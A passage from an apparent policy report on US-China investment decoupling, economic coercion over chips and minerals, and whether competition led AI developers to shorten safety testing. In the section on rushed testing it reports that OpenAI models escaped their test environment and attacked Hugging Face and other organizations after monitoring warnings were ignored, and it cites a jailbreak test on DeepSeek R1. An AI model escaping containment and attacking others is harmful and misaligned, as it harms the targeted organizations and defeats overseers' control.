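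An investor may still ask a single company to test its models more thoroughly for that company's own good. The investor takes a legal risk when it uses shares in several rivals to make them all slow down, which is also how shared ownership would restrain a race most effectively. An American fund with shares in both countries would also lose the outbound investment rule's exception for listed shares if it gained the right to appoint a director of a Chinese developer.

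A law could set one pace for every American developer without a private agreement between them, and Amodei proposed principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. The law would not bind developers in China. An investor who tried to persuade them to keep the same pace would have no exemption from antitrust law, and Chinese officials might see the attempt as American pressure.

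## Economic ties used for coercion

Since late 2024, Washington and Beijing have repeatedly used export controls against each other, mainly on advanced chips and on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Neither has made much use of minority shareholdings like those Americans still hold in Chinese AI companies. Governments have acted against foreign owners who controlled whole technology companies, and those owners could do little about it. Financial decoupling therefore seems to remove only a small part of either country's coercive leverage.

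### Why networks have hubs

In their theory of weaponized interdependence, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that globalization concentrated power, because newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. Other scholars had expected globalization to spread power widely, because countries would come to depend on each other in many ways.

One of their main examples is SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment instructions. In the early 1970s, First National City Bank of New York was developing its own messaging system. European banks and some of its American competitors did not want to depend on it, so they set up SWIFT as a cooperative. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. Each new member made SWIFT more useful to the next, and it grew into a hub that almost none of the banks could do without. By 2016, it served some 11,000 institutions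 in more than 200 countries.

A large hub can also handle each transaction more cheaply than a small one. Once most companies use it, leaving makes sense only if many others leave at the same time. Companies build hubs to save money, but governments can later use them to coerce foreigners.

### Surveillance and denial

Governments can use a hub to monitor its users, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect." The US Treasury did this after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when it obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. Governments can also cut users off from the hub, which is the "chokepoint effect." In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after American pressure and a European Union decision.

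To do either, a government needs legal authority over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it use that authority. American intelligence agencies could make internet companies hand over foreigners' data, but Washington had no comparable power to make those companies cut other countries off. The EU had legal authority over SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, but it had no equivalent of the US Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions, and it could act only when all its member states agreed.

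Some markets have no hub to control. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which buyers can get from many different countries.

American shareholdings in Chinese AI companies are not much of a hub either. An American fund's 5% stake in a Chinese developer ties it to one company, and many other investors could supply the same money. The dollar is a hub, but Washington can cut a Chinese company off from dollar payments whether or not Americans own any of its shares.

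### How much a cutoff costs

The sanctions expert Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near-monopoly to control a chokepoint; merely leading a market gives it much less leverage. The dollar, for example, is involved in nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions, Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths.

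A standard formula from trade economics helps to explain why. Suppose a buyer spends a share s of its budget for some input on suppliers that a foreign government controls. The number ε measures how easily the buyer can switch: if those suppliers raise their relative price by 1%, their relative sales fall by ε%. If the government cuts off the supply, the cost of getting the same benefit from the remaining suppliers rises to:

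new cost ÷ old cost = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (ε − 1))

| Share of spending cut off | Cost increase if the input is hard to replace (ε = 2) | Cost increase if it is easier to replace (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 3% |
| 50% | 100% | 19% |
| 90% | 900% | 78% |

For an input that is hard to replace, a cutoff by a supplier that provides nine tenths of the supply is nine times as costly as a cutoff by one that provides half. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can produce more at the same price, so it probably understates the damage in the first few months.

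Money is much easier to replace than chips. With an ε of 10, losing investors who supplied a tenth of a company's funds would raise its cost of capital by about 1%. Even if Americans had supplied 37% of the funds, the upper limit in CSET's figures for 2015 to 2021, the increase would have been about 5%. A famous venture fund also brings advice and introductions, which are harder to replace than its money, but nothing in this calculation suggests that losing American shareholders would hurt a company as much as losing Nvidia's chips.

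### Chips against minerals

In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 cover story for Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman argued that other countries had begun to use economic chokepoints against the United States. Washington had used them against others for more than two decades and faced little of the same in return. Farrell and Newman saw the "framework deal" that Washington announced with China in June 2025 as the start of a new period, in which US rivals had chokepoints of their own.

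The table lists the main moves in the exchange over chips and minerals.

| Date | American move | Chinese move |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Tightens limits on chip exports | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Threatens very high tariffs | Requires licenses to export seven rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Extends export restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted companies | Adds five more rare earths and claims control over some foreign products that contain Chinese ones |
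| November 2025 | Lowers tariffs and suspends the rule on subsidiaries | Suspends the October controls and the December 2024 ban |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote use of American chips and sales to five more countries | Threatens countermeasures, then extends its suspension of the 2024 ban |

Within weeks of China's April 2025 licensing rules, purchasing managers in North America, Europe and East Asia were scrambling for supplies, and a few factories were considering shorter shifts (Freymann, 2025, *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold*). Accounts differ on what provoked the rules. *China's Long Economic War* (Liu, 2025) treats them as a response to tariffs, while *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes them as retaliation for American chip controls. If Liu is right, the rules began as part of a tariff war and only later became part of the contest over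 AI.

The exchange that autumn is the best evidence in the sequence that hard-to-replace goods can deter. In late September, Washington put many more Chinese companies under export restrictions. Beijing responded in October with its broadest rare-earth controls so far. By November, both had suspended their new measures. According to Ganglani, President Trump lowered tariffs, and Beijing agreed to pause the rare-earth controls, buy soybeans again and crack down on fentanyl ingredients.

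The threats led to only a partial truce. China also suspended its December 2024 mineral ban, but both sides kept other controls. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), the April 2025 licensing rules stayed in force, including those for two metals used in missile magnets. China also kept its ban on exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The United States kept its ban on selling its most advanced AI chips to China.

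They also failed to prevent the next American measure. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centers. It also required export licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Treasury, which runs the outbound investment rule, wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

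Beijing threatened countermeasures but did not use its strongest one, the mineral ban. Eight days later, it extended the ban's suspension until January 27, 2027, even though South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers had halted some shipments to Chinese buyers because of American controls, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), thought that Beijing saw Trump as less hostile than some of his officials and wanted to keep his goodwill. Beijing may also have been saving the ban for a more serious dispute. The suspension lasts two months, so Beijing can repeat the threat in January without giving anything up.

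Coercion over chips and minerals did not stop Trump and Xi from talking about AI safety. In September they agreed on a channel for discussing it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, three days after the new chip rule, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). However, neither leader appears to have offered chips or minerals in return for safer AI.

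### Does coercion speed up self-reliance?

A country that fears a cutoff can try to build its own substitute, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the cutoff seems. Suppose losing foreign chips would cost a country 100 and building a domestic industry would cost 30. If its leaders put the chance of a cutoff at 10%, their expected loss is only 10, so they keep buying abroad. If the supplier then uses a brief cutoff to win a concession, they may raise their estimate to 50%. Their expected loss is now 50, so they build the industry, and the supplier's next threat is much weaker.

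Farrell and Newman expected that states threatened with economic coercion would try to depend less on the networks used against them. Washington's 2018 ban on American companies supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE appears to have prompted Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. After Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT, Russian officials began looking for other ways to make payments. American allies could do more damage than China or Russia by leaving these networks, because they are more likely to control a hub or be able to build one.

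However, Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, four years before the ZTE ban, so China's program cannot be only a response to coercion. Chip controls probably made the program larger and more urgent, as Kyle Chan argued at Brookings, but nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without them. Self-reliance can also slow AI development for some years, because engineers must adapt their software to weaker domestic chips.

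The reaction appears in the United States too. Freymann's essay, for example, is a plan for ending American dependence on Chinese minerals. But mines and refineries take years to build, so China may keep this chokepoint for some time after the United States decides to end that dependence.

A country can become more self-reliant without doing less safety work. A government might pay for new chip factories without pressing AI developers to release models sooner. But a developer that expects to lose its supply of chips has a reason to start its largest training runs before the next restriction, which could leave less time to study the results.

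### Nexperia

Disputes over foreign-owned technology companies are a better test of how much ownership matters in a conflict. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips that carmakers use in very large numbers. Its owner, Wingtech, is a Chinese company listed in Shanghai.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government ordered Nexperia not to move assets or replace managers without permission. A court in Amsterdam then suspended its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and took away most of Wingtech's control over the company. Dutch officials said they feared that Europe would lose Nexperia's technology and production. The American rule on subsidiaries, issued a day before the Dutch order, threatened to restrict Nexperia too, because Wingtech was already on the Entity List. The Dutch government denied acting at Washington's request.

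Wingtech could not reverse these decisions as a shareholder, but Beijing had leverage because Nexperia makes many of its chips in Europe and sends most of them to China for packaging. On October 4, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers on several continents soon warned that they might have to stop production. Beijing began to allow civilian exports again in November, after the truce with Washington, and the Dutch government suspended its order that month.

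China's export ban therefore achieved part of its aim, but the court's ruling stayed in force and the company split into hostile Dutch and Chinese sides. The Dutch side stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese side. Wingtech's revenue fell by 94% in the first half of 2026, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Part of that fall was probably an accounting effect, since Wingtech could no longer count the sales of businesses it did not control.

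Both sides then went to court. A Chinese court froze Nexperia's holdings in four Chinese subsidiaries, along with other assets worth more than $300 million (Global Times, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026). Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion, alleging that they built a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). If the allegation is true, a dispute over ownership sped up China's self-reliance much as a cutoff of chips might.

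In November 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or pay penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). In practice, each country's courts control the part of Nexperia on their own territory, regardless of who owns the shares.

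### TikTok

ByteDance owned TikTok's American business, but the United States had power over the users, app stores and data centers that the business needed. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell the business or lose access to all three. The law's supporters feared that Beijing could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcing it while he looked for a buyer.

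Beijing could obstruct a sale of TikTok because Chinese law requires a license to export recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos to show. A deal was close in April 2025, but after Trump announced new tariffs, ByteDance told the White House that Beijing would not approve it. As in the Nexperia dispute, the owner's government had leverage because it controlled something the other side could not easily replace.

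The companies completed a deal in January 2026 that put a new joint venture in charge of the American app's data security, content moderation and algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15% each, and affiliates of existing ByteDance investors took about 30%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%. It also kept TikTok's American advertising and shopping businesses and licenses the algorithm to the venture.

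Global investors, including large American firms, already owned about 60% of ByteDance when Congress acted to force a sale. Lawmakers evidently expected Beijing to have more influence over the company than its owners did, since they would have had much less reason to act if they had believed those shareholders could control it. This seriously weakens the idea that American investors could make a Chinese developer run more safety tests.

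### Manus

The roles were reversed in the dispute over Manus, in which the Chinese government objected to American ownership. Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The startup behind it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore after raising $75 million in a 2025 round led by the American venture fund Benchmark, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

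Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities soon opened an investigation, and in the spring of 2026 they cited national security and ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it gave the company up.

Beijing could do this even though Manus was by then a Singaporean company with an American owner. Beijing's power may have come partly from its authority over technology and people that had left China, and partly from Meta's financial ties to the country. Meta earned about $18 billion from China in 2024, mostly from Chinese businesses that advertise to customers abroad, so it had little reason to fight over a $2 billion startup.

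In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). If $1 billion was the full price, Meta stood to lose about half of what it had paid. By September, Manus was operating independently, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) described discussions that could make the Chinese company Tencent its largest shareholder.

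Washington had also treated Manus as Chinese when it reviewed Benchmark's investment. A startup with roots in China may therefore face objections from Washington to its American investors and from Beijing to its American buyer, even after it leaves China.

### The investor's power and the host government's

| | Nexperia | TikTok in the United States | Manus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Wingtech (China) | ByteDance (China) | Meta (United States) |
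| Government that acted against the owner | The Netherlands | The United States | China |
| What it demanded | Limits on Wingtech's control | A sale | Reversal of the purchase |
| Likely source of its power | Authority over the Dutch head office | Control of access to American users | Authority over the founders' technology, and Meta's business in China |
| Result | The company split in two | ByteDance kept a minority stake | Meta gave up the company |

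An investor has leverage over a company if it can vote out the managers or refuse them money, but a host government that can take away those rights, or the investment itself, has leverage over the investor. Wingtech, ByteDance and Meta each began with full control of the business in dispute, which is far more control than any American fund has over a Chinese AI developer. None could use that control to get what it wanted from the host government.

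These disputes support part of the coercion argument, since governments exploited foreign ownership three times within about two years. But they acted because they feared what a foreign owner might do with the company, and none took an asset to extract a concession on AI development. They also acted against controlling owners, while most of the American stakes left in Chinese AI are small and passive. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have threatened to seize such stakes at any point in the exchange over chips and minerals.

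Small shareholders may not be worth threatening. If Beijing froze Americans' shares in Alibaba, it would hurt some American savers but also frighten the foreign investors that other Chinese companies want to attract. Restricting rare earth exports can stop an American factory within weeks and probably does China less harm.

Investors might still reasonably expect to recover less than their full share in a crisis. Wingtech's shares lost more than 70% of their value in the first ten and a half months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Such doubts weaken any restraint that a stake provides, even if no one interferes with the stake.

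### Could investors demand safety?

Leverage could make AI safer if someone used it to stop a reckless developer. In the example of two companies that can skip their safety tests, each gains 30 by doing so. A threat would change a company's decision only if the company would lose more than 30 if the threat were carried out.

If an American investor withdraws, the company loses at most what it costs to replace that investor. If the company relies on Americans for a tenth of its funds, that cost might be 1 or 2. Losing all its advanced chips could put most of its expected earnings at risk. So a government that wanted to enforce safety tests abroad would have much more leverage if it threatened to cut off chips than if it threatened to withdraw investment.

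The United States cannot threaten to stop selling its best AI chips to China because it already bans those sales. It could instead offer to sell some of them to Chinese developers that accept inspections. It could also offer to allow American investment in those developers, since Treasury can lift its ban. A Chinese developer would value the investment much less than the chips, and Beijing might tell the developer to refuse the money, as it reportedly told several companies to refuse American capital in 2026.

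American officials have not publicly made either offer. The known demands in these disputes concerned tariffs, soybeans, fentanyl, export controls and the ownership of companies, and none required a developer to test its models for longer. Governments could use financial leverage to restrain a reckless rival, but there is no clear example of their having done so. Chinese officials might also suspect that a six-month testing requirement was meant to give American companies a six-month lead.

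Washington could also require an American fund with a board seat at a Chinese lab to report what it learned there. Financial decoupling removes this small version of the panopticon effect, but Washington can get similar information on a larger scale through chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that the November 2026 rule requires foreign data centers that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their users. These records could help Washington find out who is renting enough computing power to train a large model, though not how carefully the developer tests it.

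### Less to fear, or less to hold back a rival?

According to the coercion argument, removing foreign shareholdings will calm a race because governments will have less to fear. This may be true where the foreign owner has real control. After the TikTok deal, American officials had less reason to worry that Beijing would influence the app. Selling a 2% stake in a listed AI developer would not reassure officials in the same way, because few of them were worried about the stake.

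The Chinese government's main economic fear in AI is losing access to advanced chips. If Americans sold all their shares in Chinese AI companies, Chinese developers would depend on American chip designs as much as before. Their government would have the same reason to hurry toward self-reliance, and the United States would still need Chinese rare earths.

The process of separation can also cause alarm. The Dutch government intervened at Nexperia to make Europe's chip supply more secure, and within a week China's response had put that supply at risk. A forced sale of AI shareholdings would probably provoke a milder reaction, because fewer factories depend on them, but Beijing could still read the sale as a sign that tighter chip controls were coming.

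The loss of restraint also looks small for now. Washington would keep its influence over chips and dollar payments, and losing access to either can hurt a Chinese developer far more than losing its American shareholders. If Chinese companies learn to make chips as good as Nvidia's, the United States would have fewer ways short of force to pressure a dangerous Chinese AI project, and any remaining financial ties would matter more.

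## Safety decisions at AI companies under competition

American AI developers have rushed tests and loosened written commitments under competitive pressure, mostly from other American companies. Chinese developers publish too little about their testing for outsiders to tell whether it has changed. Nobody has traced a safety decision in either country to the loss of cross-border investors.

### Signs of corner-cutting

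Outsiders can look for signs that a company is cutting back on safety, such as shorter testing, weaker commitments, releases before evaluations are finished, and a smaller share of staff and computing power for safety. Each of these signs can be misleading. A week of automated tests may cover more than a month of manual ones, and a company may drop a commitment because it was unworkable. A developer can also spend a smaller share of its budget on safety but more in total, since 5% of $10 billion is five times as much as 10% of $1 billion.

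Resources are the hardest of these to observe. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that studied how to control very capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI did not publish figures that would show whether the team received the promised share.

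A cut in testing, even an obvious one, is evidence of unsafe racing only if a rival caused it. A company may also hurry because it is short of money or has promised a customer a delivery date. Statements by insiders are the best evidence of motive, though managers may blame competitors for decisions they would have made anyway.

### Tests before a deadline

The clearest case is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had nine days to test it and no time to double-check their work, because executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which began on May 14.

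In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models. Testers of GPT-4, an earlier model, had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and the newspaper named Google, Meta and xAI as rivals. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both explanations could be true, but automated tests mostly look for dangers people have already thought of.

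Hurried testing had more visible consequences in 2026. Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its latest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organizations. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

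The executives reportedly mentioned a release date but no rival. The competitive explanation came from an outside security specialist, Joshua Saxe, who thought OpenAI was more focused on beating competitors than on protecting its own systems. A Chinese summary of the Times report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), quotes Saxe and adds that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and decided not to release one called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company hurried before the accident and slowed down after it, with no known change of owners in between that would explain the shift.

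Former employees have made similar complaints. David Robinson helped write OpenAI's risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases before he resigned. He wrote in October 2026 that the company rushed from one launch to the next without enough careful control, according to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). The article also reports that a departing Anthropic researcher accused Anthropic and its competitors of putting technical leadership ahead of safety. In the article's account, neither person singles out a Chinese company.

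Three employees whom OpenAI fired that month say the company punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). If the employees are right, OpenAI became less tolerant of dissent, but that could have happened without a close rival.

### Exceptions for a rival's conduct

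OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it requires before release. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

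The clause names no company or country, so a release by Meta or by the Chinese developer DeepSeek could trigger it. It has a reasonable basis, because OpenAI prevents fewer attacks by withholding help with cyberattacks if anyone can already download a model that provides it. But if every developer adopts a clause like this, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

Google and Meta published related provisions in February 2025. Google wrote that its adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under its framework, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger that rival models already pose counts for less. Both provisions apply to domestic and foreign rivals.

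Anthropic's policy changed more. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if it could not make more capable models safe. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

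In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders thought that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were moving fast.

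Kaplan did not limit this to American or Chinese competitors. Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition: its tests often could not establish whether a model was dangerous, Washington had become less interested in regulation, and a single company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements. The change clearly weakened a commitment, but it does not prove that Anthropic then tested its models less.

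Some later changes went in the opposite direction. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whether or not its rivals did so, and Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had begun work. Amodei also says competition can spread good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, but competition for recruits could plausibly raise standards in this way.

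### When the rival is Chinese

The best-documented case of a Chinese rival changing an American developer's plans followed DeepSeek's release of R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. A week later, Sam Altman praised R1 and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He did not say that OpenAI would test them less, so this is firm evidence that the company hurried but only weak evidence that it cut corners.

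On February 4, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In its announcement, Google referred to a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. It did not name China, though many readers would have assumed the competition included China. The pledge concerned how people use AI rather than how long Google tests it.

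Amodei sees domestic competition as a reason to coordinate and Chinese competition as a limit on how far American companies should slow down. In his September essay, he blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom and said that coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead. In November he rejected a complete pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

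The race with China is more prominent in arguments about regulation. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the race came up in a dispute over a June 2026 executive order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote around that time that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America." Fear of China could lead to weaker rules for all AI companies, even if none of them shortened a test because of DeepSeek.

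But that fear has also delayed American models. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they returned. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* says the government's pressure followed a hacking incident linked to China. In this case, rivalry with China led to more security work.

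### What Chinese developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, has outside experts grade developers on safety. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received C+ and Google DeepMind received C. Among the Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek received D and Alibaba received D−. The American companies Meta and xAI also received D, so the gap between the top three and the rest was larger than that between the weaker American companies and the Chinese ones. These grades may be out of date, because the institute has since published a Summer 2026 edition, listed among its recent projects in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

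The grades depend heavily on what companies publish. The institute has cautioned that voluntary disclosure is less customary among Chinese companies, which rely more on government regulation. When it awarded the December grades, none of the three Chinese developers had published a framework like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. They may have run tests they did not describe.

Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem. In September 2025, a unit of the US Commerce Department tested models using a common trick for getting around refusals. A version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The gap is too large to dismiss just because the testers worked for a government that competes with China. The results show how strong the safeguards were, but not how long DeepSeek worked on them or whether a rival made it hurry.

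In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross. They tested Chinese and American models and found that none had crossed a red line. No Chinese developer is known to have published an exception to its safety commitments based on a rival's conduct.

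Chinese law is stricter than American law in that it has had national rules for companies offering generative AI to the public since August 2023. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and a government filing. A related standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them political or social. A Chinese developer therefore cannot simply skip these tests to beat a competitor. But the tests focus on what a model writes, and a developer could pass them without checking carefully whether its model can break out of a test environment.

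Chinese developers do not usually report how many weeks they tested a model or how much of their computing power they used for safety. If one of them had halved its testing after American investors left, outsiders would probably not know.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, which also develop models. The text is one page long (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

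The accord calls for four layers of protection at each company. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. An internal team makes sure these controls work, an independent auditor evaluates them, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

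Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It has no penalties, does not require companies to publish their audits, and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding." Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it lets companies decide how much oversight they get. The accord does mention that laws might follow, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start."

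Gan expects the accord to have no effect on speed, because each lab can still devote as much computing power as it likes to research and still gains as much from getting ahead. In his model, audits can still reduce danger in other ways. If they lead every lab to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the main scenario falls from 75% to about 54%. Labs offset part of the benefit by raising research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which leaves less for customers. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, the chance would be about 4%.

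Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25% more productive and labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But the labs would speed up, which would bring the chance back up to 66%. Making the four layers legally required would still leave each lab free to race. The model assumes that labs respond only to payoffs, so it may not account for cases where an auditor persuades a board to delay a dangerous AI model.

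### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Reuters reported plans for the first official dialogue on AI under Trump. Asia Times expected it to cover the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property.

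Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner, which also quoted an analyst who predicted that the two sides would start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model". Bessent's department runs the outbound investment rule, so the official restricting investment in Chinese AI was also to lead talks with China about the dangers of AI.

US and Chinese economic officials met in New York before Xi's state visit in September and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though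 the White House used Trump's term "super intelligence." In November, Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and attacked an American hospital, Beijing could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But neither announcement set common tests, inspections or limits on the speed of development, so a developer would still gain as much by skipping its tests.

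Financial ties could matter more if the talks led to a treaty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a case where countries limit the computing power used to train a model but cannot shut down one another's data centers. Countries would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke notes that a good reputation is especially valuable to countries that expect to keep gaining from trade. Investment could provide a similar reason to comply, and decoupling would weaken it. This possible effect lies in the future, so it would not explain any change in testing so far.

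### The dates compared

The table compares the dates of decisions by American companies with the dates of three steps in American investment policy: Biden's August 2023 order, the start of the outbound investment rule in January 2025, and the December 2025 law.

| Decision | Rival | Time since the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests GPT-4o in nine days (May 2024) | Google | Nine months |
| OpenAI brings releases forward (January 2025) | DeepSeek | Less than a month |
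| Google drops its pledge on weapons (February 2025) | Global competition; no country named | One month |
| OpenAI gives testers only days (April 2025) | Google, Meta and xAI | Just over three months |
| OpenAI adds its clause on rivals (April 2025) | Any frontier developer | Just over three months |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause (February 2026) | Competitors in general | Two months |

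Three of the six decisions came within three months after a step, but that could be chance. The three-month periods after these steps cover almost a quarter of the time between August 2023 and the Treasury's proposal of October 2026. If six decisions fell at random in that time, there would be about a 15% chance of three or more landing in those periods. Two of the three also came within about two weeks of R1's release, which is a much more direct explanation for their timing.

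The order of events also weakens the case for a link with decoupling. Most of the recorded fall in American venture investment came in 2022, before any decision in the table. Anthropic's policy already included its exception for a reckless rogue state in September 2023, more than a year before the investment rule took effect. The two governments launched their AI dialogue about three weeks after the Treasury proposed to widen its ban, so the proposal did not prevent talks on safety.

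The safety measures of autumn 2026 do not fit the opposite theory either, that decoupling makes racing less intense. Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators and the White House accord both came before the October proposal. Amodei attributed his change of mind to the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to speed up its own development, not to any easing of foreign pressure.

### Other explanations

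Domestic competition explains more of these decisions than Chinese competition does, partly because Chinese models lag behind American ones. Finke puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. An American lab that tests for an extra month gives up about a seventh of that lead, but it may lose first place to an American rival that is only a week behind. The lag protects American labs less where customers accept a slightly older model at a much lower price. A Chinese company can also surprise the leaders, as DeepSeek did with R1.

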